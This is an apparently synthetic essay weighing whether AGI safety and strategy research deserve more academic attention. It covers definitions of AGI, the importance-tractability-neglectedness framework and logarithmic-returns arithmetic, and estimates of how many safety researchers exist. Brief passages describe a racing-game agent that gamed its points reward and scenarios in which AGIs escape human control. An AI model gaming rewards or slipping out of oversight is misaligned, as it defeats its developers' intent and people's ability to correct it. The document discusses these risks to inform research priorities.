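# Does AGI research deserve more academic attention?

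## What does the question ask?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as humans, or more so, across most intellectual work. A narrow AI such as a chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, while an AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and plan an experiment. Several companies say they intend to build one. Some researchers think AGI could matter more than almost any other technology, that few people study how to make its arrival go well, and that more academics should. Others reply that worries about AGI are speculative, and that a handful of academics is enough until people know more.

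The question covers both whether to put more effort into building AGI and whether to put more effort into studying its safety and consequences. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other, and a lot of confusion in the debate comes from treating them as the same decision.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that new technologies could set off arms races. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. Such systems would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He focused on whether they could replace people because a fully automated war machine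 would not get tired, make mistakes or resist orders as people do.

The phrase spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that all other systems, even the chess computer Deep Blue, were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the term. He concedes that "general" is a poor word, since no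 real system is good at everything.

According to *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute's critical account of the industry, OpenAI and other companies revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s, first as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later as part of their marketing.

### Why people dispute the definition

Most of the rival definitions of AGI sound alike, but they measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them by what each counts as an achievement. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, for example, rates systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It placed the leading language models of its day at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and no system at "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by the term. François Chollet,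 who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, disregards accumulated skill and considers how efficiently a system learns new skills on unfamiliar problems. Another definition is financial. According to the AI Now Institute, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

The most detailed attempt at a test for AGI adapts tests that psychologists use on people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning and keep what one has learned. The scale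 leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict which jobs AI will automate.

To see how much depends on the choice of definition, Aguilera Briones tested one bold claim against six positions on what AGI means. The claim was that present systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed under the definition based on task performance and failed under three others, including the psychological one and Chollet's. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement. But an earlier dispute also shows, without relying on these scores, that the answer depends on the definition. When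 a research team announced in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, its critics largely accepted the account of what the model did, but disputed whether that counted as general intelligence.

Forecasts also depend on wording, even when many readers would think two phrases describe the same event. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that give a 50% chance that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the forecast doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

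Some researchers object to the whole idea of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching a human is the wrong test. Some conclude that AGI is a poor goal for research.

This dispute over the definition matters less than one might expect for the question of academic attention. Aguilera Briones says that safety research, on how AI systems behave and what risks they carry, can go ahead without anyone settling the label. The cases for and against more attention are both about systems that could do most intellectual work, whatever people call them. The definition does matter for counting AGI researchers, since a broad one includes thousands of ordinary AI researchers and a strict one leaves very few.

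### The kinds of work that "AGI research" can name

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Most people picture this kind of research when they hear that someone is "working on AGI".

AI safety research is technical work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and avoid large-scale harm. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, describes developers who trained a program to play a racing game by rewarding it for points. They expected it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished. Safety researchers want to know how to rule out the same mistake in a system that runs something important.

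AI strategy research is about how AGI would affect societies and how they should handle it. It includes work in economics, politics, law, philosophy and forecasting. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) illustrates the border between safety and strategy. Some of the proposals it covers constrain an AGI from outside, for instance by limiting its contact with the world. Others work on its internal design, for instance by having it learn human values. Both kinds are safety research. The rest call for action by society, such as regulating AGI research or giving it up, and working out whether those would succeed is strategy research.

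AI ethics research is related to AGI research and often confused with it. It studies the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy, and does not need to assume that AGI will ever exist. The split between research on present and future systems is not new. Sotala and Yampolskiy described two separate communities working on how machines should make moral decisions, one focused on advanced AGI and the other on current applications.

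The answer may depend on which work counts as "AGI research", since someone can want more of one kind and less of another. For example, a Brookings commentary warns that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky before researchers make progress on getting AI to do what its developers want. It supports continued research on that problem in today's models. But it says that aligning a future superintelligence is not an urgent priority, and that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more immediate harms.

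### What counts as attention

"Attention" is nearly as loose a word as "AGI". It can mean how many researchers work on the subject, how many papers they publish, or how much funding they receive. It can also mean the subject's standing within a discipline, such as whether choosing it helps or harms a doctoral student's job prospects.

Different measures of academic attention can give different results. Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, and one of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outside any university. A search of AI journals would miss the paper, and a count of university posts would include only one of the two. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues counts as one paper but has 33 authors, most of whom presumably spend most of their time on something else. A company can also spend heavily on a problem without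 publishing anything.

Standing is the hardest of these to measure. AGI researchers have held their own annual conference since 2008, which might suggest an established field. But Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite work by Selmer Bringsjord that treats belief in AGI this century as a matter of faith, which belongs in religion rather than in science or engineering. A young academic whose senior colleagues share that view has a reason to choose another subject, even if funding is available. Publicity is separate from standing and funding. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but signing it took little time and did not in itself add researchers to the field.

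### The argument for more attention

The argument concerns safety and strategy research, and runs as follows.

1. AGI may arrive, and the stakes would be very large, for good or ill.
2. Few researchers study how to make it go well.
3. There is useful work that additional researchers could do now.
4. Therefore more effort should go into that work.

The large stakes include existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways this could happen. In one, people hand over more and more decisions to AGIs because they benefit from doing so, until replacing the machines becomes very difficult. In the other, AGIs become far more numerous or intelligent so quickly that nobody has the chance to correct mistakes. In either case, a powerful system would not have to be malevolent, because indifference to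 human survival could be enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) thinks that with so much at stake and a reasonable basic case for danger, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

The claim that few researchers work on the problem is about numbers, while the claim that useful work is available now rests partly on lead times. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that getting an AGI to learn human values, which is only one approach, may require economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AGI researchers, and that some of their problems may need to be solved well before anyone builds an AGI.

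Nothing in these premises supports building AGI faster. Someone could accept all of them and want capability research to stop tomorrow.

### The argument that a few people suffice

Put in the same form, the opposing position is this.

1. People know too little about AGI to study its dangers to much purpose.
2. Society can best handle such problems when they appear, or are close enough to examine.
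3. Therefore a few people are enough for now.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a magazine essay, supports the claim about ignorance. It accepts forecasting near-term AI and debating the harms those forecasts suggest, but holds that the unknowns multiply as one looks further ahead, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. On handling problems as they appear, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, recommends work on existing AI systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. It argues that institutions that reduce present risks would also be well placed to meet new ones as people come to understand them. It also favours concrete steps against future risks where such steps are possible. Others have argued that later efforts will be more effective because researchers can fit them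 to AGI as it takes shape.

Few on this side want no researchers at all. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the legal scholar Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait, but wanted people to gather more information in the meantime. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical of AGI risk overall, but still judged additional research valuable.

The two arguments overlap more than their conclusions suggest, and much of the disagreement is about timing. Someone can agree that the stakes are large and the researchers few, and still think that early work would mostly be wasted.

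### How far AI has come

Both arguments took shape when AGI seemed remote. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that many researchers expected it within twenty to one hundred years, and listed well-known scientists, including Gordon Moore and Steven Pinker, who thought it was far off. In July 2025, Brookings still called the potential for general intelligence remote. But test scores had been climbing quickly. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the total rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 in about two years. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics, where GPT-4 had earned less than half, and seven of the ten points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where GPT-4 had earned none. Those scores date from 2025, so they are a minimum for late 2026 and don't show how much higher the newest systems score.

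## Why would a large but neglected problem deserve more researchers?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom charted how many papers the Scopus database listed in August 2012 for searches on human extinction, dung beetles, "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate". According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a book chapter critical of his work, there were 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom thought it striking that less important topics attracted so much more work.

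The comparison depends on the search terms. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that a repeat of the Scopus search in March 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. In JSTOR, a database mainly of humanities and social science, "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. That is more than the 43,926 for "genocide", a much more established subject, so the search may have picked up papers that contain both words anywhere in the text. The chapter also points out that many scholars study particular dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, without using Bostrom's vocabulary. Bostrom largely agrees, saying in a note to his paper that work on extinction as such is rare but that a great deal of literature bears on individual risks.

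*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to compare the two topics more fairly. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) A Google Scholar search for works since 2018 found 1,830 on dung beetles and 449 on human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the extinction total to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Leaving out bare citations cut the beetle total to 1,080, which put extinction ahead. But when the post's author read a sample of the papers, the beetle papers were all about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with extinction, so there are probably still more papers on dung beetles.

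A paper count like this is reasonable evidence that universities pay more people to study one subject than another, and that papers on the first are easier to publish. It is weak evidence about total effort, because governments and other bodies outside academia probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. It also doesn't show how much good another paper would do.

*Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, an early reply to Bostrom in Popular Science, called the comparison wrong-headed because if a topic exists, somebody will make it their life's work. This is a fair defence of entomologists, who do nothing wrong by studying beetles and might not be much help with research on extinction. It also fits the view that a handful of specialists is enough, since some people will specialise in extinction too. But it only explains why each subject has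 someone working on it. Bostrom's complaint was about how many people do, and judging that requires some idea of what an additional researcher would achieve.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual framework for this question weighs three factors: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work helps) and neglectedness (how little work people are already doing). According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find good uses for charitable money that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made it quantitative. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, adopted his version and calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness.

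In the quantitative form each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person (or extra dollar)

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person, which is what someone choosing a field wants to know. If 100 people work on a problem, one more is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase in staff solves 0.1% of the problem, the newcomer's contribution is worth a thousandth of solving the whole problem. If 10,000 people already work on it, one more is only a 0.01% increase.

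Because problems differ so much in size, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses a logarithmic scale. Two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the factors. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with 10,000 gets 4. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, an introduction to the framework, calls it an equation that very few people try to solve, and most use it as a way of thinking.

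It is easy to bias the answer by accident. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that importance and neglectedness must be measured for the same problem. It would be a mistake to judge AGI's importance by everything it might do, but its neglectedness by counting only the few people whose job title mentions AGI safety.

Much useful work may also come from people who aren't trying to solve the problem. In the 80,000 Hours article's example, few people study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but most of the progress has probably come from biomedical research in general. An engineer who makes a commercial chatbot follow instructions more reliably may likewise be contributing to AGI safety. 80,000 Hours normally counts only deliberate effort, and accounts for other work by lowering the tractability score, since other people will already have tried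 many of the promising ideas.

### What the next researcher adds

The case for neglected fields rests on an assumption about how progress grows with effort. The common one is logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of effort yields the same amount of progress. Let S be the stakes, k the tractability of the problem and R the number of researchers. The value of the field's work is then

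V = S·k·ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 100 researchers to 200 adds S·k·ln(2), or about 0.69·S·k. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds exactly the same, although it takes a hundred times as many new people. The contribution of one more person is the slope of the curve:

dV/dR = S·k/R

The value of adding one more researcher to a problem is proportional to the problem's importance and tractability, and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it.

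If two fields have equal stakes (S) and equal tractability (k), but one has 1,100 researchers and the other 110,000, the next researcher adds S·k/1,100 to the first and S·k/110,000 to the second, which is 100 times more in the smaller field. If total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the larger field has still achieved roughly 1.7 times as much overall, since ln(110,000) is about 11.6 and ln(1,100) about 7.0, but with 100 times as many people. Someone who compared only the fields' total achievements would therefore choose the wrong field for the next researcher.

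The advantage shrinks as researchers join the smaller field. If that field grew to 11,000 researchers, the next person would be worth only ten times more there than in the larger one. To cancel the original advantage, the larger field's problem would have to matter 100 times as much, be 100 times as tractable, or combine the two, such as ten times each.

### Where the logarithm comes from

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) defends the assumption for fields that contain many different one-off problems, as most research fields do. He calls it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

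His theoretical argument assumes that problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that the hard ones are not, on the whole, more valuable than the easy ones. Suppose a field has ten problems that would each take a researcher about one year, ten that would each take ten years and ten that would each take a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 years of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch is worth about the same, so the field needs ten times as much work for each successive gain of the same size.

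Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing about difficulty and spread their effort evenly over every open problem. His model had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. After 200 units of effort the field had solved 16 of them, and after 1,000 units it had solved 58. Under logarithmic returns, the benefit of an additional unit should have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, but it fell to about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it should have halved, but it fell only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems covering a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9, much closer to two. So the logarithmic approximation holds reasonably well even when researchers choose problems blindly, as long as the field isn't close to running out of them.

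The observed evidence for logarithmic returns is rougher. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher noted that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also stayed roughly steady despite exponentially growing spending, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. Both examples come from large, established fields, and one wouldn't expect a field that is a few years old to behave the same way.

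Some evidence suggests that young fields behave differently. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. This number is only a loose measure of progress, but if the square root is right, then V = S·k·√R, and the next person adds S·k/(2√R). The next person in the field of 1,100 would then add only ten times as much as the next person in the field of 110,000, rather than 100 times as much.

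*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, another forum post, objects to the theory behind the law. It argues that the picture of researchers picking the low-hanging fruit first largely assumes its own conclusion, because it presupposes that lines of inquiry vary in promise by many orders of magnitude. This objection seems logically right. Cotton-Barratt's argument depends mostly on the range of difficulty, which he offers as a reasonable description of many fields but does not measure.

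His argument also leaves out fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others. Making AGI safe could be such a field, if it depends on a single solution that either works or doesn't. Here Cotton-Barratt relies on an earlier argument that the expected benefit of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty is still roughly logarithmic. Suppose the solution might need anything from 100 to 1,000,000 years of researchers' time, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. There are four such ranges, so every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The logarithm here comes from uncertainty about the problem's difficulty rather than from a supply of easier problems, and people certainly don't know how hard AGI safety is.

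### Why a field might be small for good reason

A problem may be neglected because work on it is hopeless. Ageing is again an example. According to 80,000 Hours, almost two thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, but only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think this would be very hard. Someone who looked only at the size of the problem and the shortage of researchers would be far too enthusiastic. The formula allows for hopelessness through k, but k is the hardest factor to estimate. If capable people have stayed away from a field with little track record, that is some evidence that k is low.

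80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Bostrom gives one such reason for the neglect of existential risk. Safety from extinction is a public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, and even a large country that reduces the risk captures only a small part of the benefit. Most of those who stand to gain have not been born and can't pay anyone now. This would keep effort low however useful the work was. But Bostrom also says that the biggest risks cross several disciplines and don't suit ready-made scientific methods, which helps explain why academics avoid them but is also a reason to expect slow progress. So the neglect has both good and bad reasons behind it, and nobody can say how much each contributes.

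In the example above, the smaller field would have to be 100 times less tractable to lose its advantage. According to the title of a 2022 EA Forum post by Thomas Kwa, most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, under certain assumptions. If so, a field 100 times smaller would rarely be the worse choice. But if returns follow a square-root curve, the smaller field would lose its advantage if it were only ten times less tractable.

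Very small fields may also have increasing returns, in which case each new person adds more than the last. A subject with three specialists has too few people to review papers, teach courses and build on each other's results. Some projects achieve almost nothing below a certain size. When covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Even so, raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would not have given people an appreciable chance of being vaccinated, whereas spending billions did. When returns are increasing, neglect is a reason not to join a field unless many others will join too.

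80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales but isn't sure even of that. The first people to look at a problem learn whether it is worth pursuing, which is valuable in itself, and early work can attract later money. 80,000 Hours expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations than across whole fields. Readers who find this too optimistic can use a variant of the framework by the philosophers William MacAskill and Teruji Thomas with Aron Vallinder. According to the EA Forum, it replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of additional work, for better or worse. The objection is strongest against starting a field from nothing, and it would be surprising if a field of 1,100 people were still too small to function.

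The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, which they obviously aren't. The people best suited to a subject may already be in it, so the next one to join could be well below the average. 80,000 Hours says that top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If a newcomer is a tenth as productive as the typical member of the larger field, a hundredfold advantage falls to tenfold. But when a few people do most of the good, recruiting more people is also a way of finding them. Weak newcomers might also do damage rather than just add little, for instance by publishing poor work that gives the subject a bad name. The formula can't represent that damage, because S·k/R is always positive.

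Newcomers may also work on the wrong things. Bostrom warned that additional money for existential risk might go mostly to minor risks that an established discipline can study with familiar methods, rather than to more important ones such as machine superintelligence. A field can then double its number of researchers without doubling the amount of useful work. This seems to me a more serious worry for universities than low ability, because academics have good career reasons to prefer questions their colleagues know how to judge.

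### Counting neglect twice

Another complaint is that people count neglectedness twice. *Against neglectedness*, written in 2017 by a forum user called Arepo, argues that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight with little justification. In casual use, someone might call AGI safety tractable because many easy questions remain, then add a bonus because few people work on it. This counts the same fact twice, since the easy questions remain because few people have worked on it.

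The precise definitions are meant to prevent this. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until it redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling means adding 100 people to a field of 100 but 10,000 to a field of 10,000, so the measure already adjusts for the size of the field.

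Whether that removes the double counting depends on how returns diminish as a field grows. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the number of researchers solves the same share of the problem at any field size, so tractability and neglectedness are separate. If returns follow a square root, doubling achieves ten times as much in a field 100 times larger. The larger field is then more tractable by the framework's definition, and assuming equal tractability overstates the case for the smaller one tenfold. The framework's ratios still multiply correctly, but a low headcount favors a field less than it appears to.

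In *Evaluation frameworks* (2016), Michael Dickens makes the more general criticism that the three factors matter only as proxies for the marginal impact of extra effort. Where someone can estimate that impact directly, for example from the results of a specific project, the estimate should take priority. People fall back on the factors for AGI safety because there are few such estimates. But since neglectedness is only a proxy, it is a reason to look closely at a field and, on its own, a weak reason to join it.

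### Chappell's minimal argument

One can also argue for more research without this arithmetic. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to use as few assumptions as possible. His argument is about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and goes roughly as follows.

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
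2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if progress is gradual, people could credibly lose control over their future little by little.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control.
5. Therefore the risk from AI warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

Chappell wrote this for people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. He wants to know whether they believe the risk is negligible or believe that one may ignore a risk that isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable. He leaves open what form the response should take. (Whether small probabilities can carry this much weight is a separate dispute about how much effort the stakes would justify.)

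A commenter called fergusq rejected both the premises and the conclusion. Fergusq argued that any particular decade has much less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that current language models provide little evidence for a higher figure because they can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn what they lack. Chappell answered that a decade with surprising recent progress, in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, deserves a higher estimate than one picked at random. Fergusq replied that rapid early progress has misled people before. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, and the first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell responded that saying something has a credible chance of happening is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will. Chappell's argument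 is stronger here. The Lovelace example shows that excitement can be premature, but an estimate of 1% already allows for it to be premature 99 times out of 100.

In the other half of the comment, fergusq raised a stronger objection, that AI risk is neither neglected nor tractable, and noted that it would stand even if the 1% figure were right. According to fergusq, major companies, many other organisations and some governments take the risk seriously, almost every university studies AI, and safety research receives massive funding. Fergusq also argued that nobody can research AGI because it does not exist, so most of what people call AI safety research goes into sidetracks with no measurable effect on the risk. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

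Chappell's argument doesn't really answer this question, because it doesn't address how much work people already do or how much more would help. By saying that people should not "neglect" a risk, he means that they should not ignore it. A problem that already has a large, well-funded field can still warrant urgent investigation without needing more researchers. To get from his conclusion to the need for more researchers, one has to bring k and R back into the argument.

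Fergusq's claim about tractability would mean a k close to zero, at least for technical work, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. If AGI develops out of present systems, research on those systems is research on its early versions, and if it doesn't, work on law, economics and international agreements could still be useful without a machine to examine. The claim about neglectedness conflates different things. Universities that study AI mostly do capability research or apply AI to other subjects, so their numbers don't make the safety field larger. Neglect is also a matter of degree, and the formula measures it by the number of people working on the problem. A company can take a risk seriously and assign only twenty people to it.

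## How many people work on it now?

The numbers of people in capability, safety and strategy research differ so much that a single total for "AGI researchers" would not test the premise that few people study how to make AGI go well.

### Capability research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) takes these figures from the company's filing to sell shares to the public. They cover all employees, including salespeople and safety researchers, so they don't show how many people do capability research. If just a fifth of the staff did, Anthropic would have about as many capability researchers as there were people in all of AI safety in 2025, according to the best-known count.

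Spending on computing has risen quickly too. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* (2026) gives a figure of $7.3 billion for the whole of 2025. Some of this money pays for running Claude for customers, so not all of it is research spending. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company has also made $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, and that about half of that falls due by the end of 2030.

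Staff numbers may understate the effort. Anthropic reports that Claude models made 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but a capability researcher in 2026 clearly has far more help than one had two years earlier. Safety researchers who use the same tools also have more help, so this doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the two groups.

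Anthropic is only one of several companies trying to build AGI, and many people outside those companies also work on making AI more capable. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a writer on effective altruism, estimated that there were more than 100,000 capability researchers. Counting only people who advance the state of the art would give a much lower figure, but not a small one. Capability research may have been neglected around 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a name for the subject, but it isn't now. Anyone who wants more academics to help build AGI therefore needs an argument other than neglect.

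### The count of safety and strategy staff

The best-known count of people working on AI safety comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post that updates its author's 2022 estimate. The count is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one.

| Year | Technical FTEs | Other FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

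To get the 2025 figures, the author searched for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, and found about 70 technical ones and just under 50 others. The author then estimated how many staff each had from its team page, LinkedIn presence and publications. The author calls the result "an intuitive guess", so the totals are rough.

The guesses for companies look especially low. The post's figures are 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Tom Barnes, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, guessed much higher in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (2024). He thought 10 to 20% of staff might work on safety at companies with substantial safety teams,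 such as Google DeepMind. If that was true of Anthropic at the end of 2024, it had roughly 90 to 190 safety staff. If the share held as the company grew, it had 530 to 1,060 by September 2026, and the upper figure nearly matches the post's worldwide total. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share held, but the calculation shows how much the total depends on a few guesses about large employers.

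The post's author counted only teams that work on safety full time, and acknowledged that companies might have many other staff who sometimes contribute.

### Why academics are hard to count

The same problem is worse in universities. Suppose a professor and five doctoral students each spend one day a week on alignment and the rest on ordinary language-model research. Together they do more than one full-time job's worth of safety research, but a search for AI safety organisations will probably miss them. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the post really counts people at AI safety organisations. Some academics spend nearly all their time on safety without using the label. The researcher also pointed out that the post left out several Chinese groups and listed 10 technical FTEs at the center, which had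 about 18.

By the post's figures, university groups account for about 130 of the roughly 600 technical FTEs, including 20 at Stanford's Center for AI Safety, 15 in David Krueger's group and 12 in David Bau's. The university count matters most for academic attention, but it is small and more likely to be too low than the rest of the total.

Another commenter noticed that the author had raised the figures for past years. In 2022 the author put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 at under 50, but the new figure is over 100. The commenter reasoned that if earlier counts missed people, the latest one is probably also too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025 rather than 600. The author replied that some of the revision came from a change of method. The author had previously assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, but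 now uses its present size for every year since its founding. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety staff in 2010, which is surely wrong. The commenter's adjustment may therefore be too large, although the author also agreed that the new list included organisations missing from the old one.

This assumption also makes the field's growth hard to measure. The post fits a growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs, which is probably too low because the early figures are too high. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years implies about 40% a year, but some of that rise comes from finding organisations that the first count missed. One commenter's reading of a similar chart suggests that capability research is growing by 30 to 40% a year. So the safety field has grown a lot, but it isn't clear that it is catching up.

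### How many of them study strategy?

Most of the 500 non-technical FTEs do not research the consequences of AGI, though their work may be useful. The post's itemised list adds up to 489 FTEs. Of these, 181 are at organisations that the post classes as research or forecasting, 223 are in governance, and most of the remaining 85 are in advocacy. The governance figure includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and 15 at the AI Now Institute. The advocacy figure includes 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems.

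Even the research figure includes work on other subjects. The post counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very powerful AI. The figure also omits research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, because the post classes the centre under governance, although much of what its 40 people do is research. Correcting for both still gives only about 200, excluding economists, lawyers and political scientists who study AGI from ordinary university positions.

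There is some evidence that this last group is growing. According to the post, 45 researchers listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and someone who studies how hospitals should buy diagnostic software might well choose this one.

### Why 80,000 Hours speaks of thousands

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a higher estimate, saying that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. This doesn't really contradict the figure of 1,100. The higher estimate covers a wider set of problems, including the danger that a small group could use AI to seize and keep power, as well as loss of control to the AI systems themselves. It also isn't a count of staff at a list of organisations with a safety label. If the 2025 count misses half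 of the relevant technical people and most of the part-time academics, a few thousand is about what one would expect.

As of spring 2026, there was no reliable count for that year. If the field kept growing at the post's rates (21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the others), it would have about 1,400 FTEs by autumn 2026. This is an extrapolation from a rough figure, and the true number could easily be twice as high.

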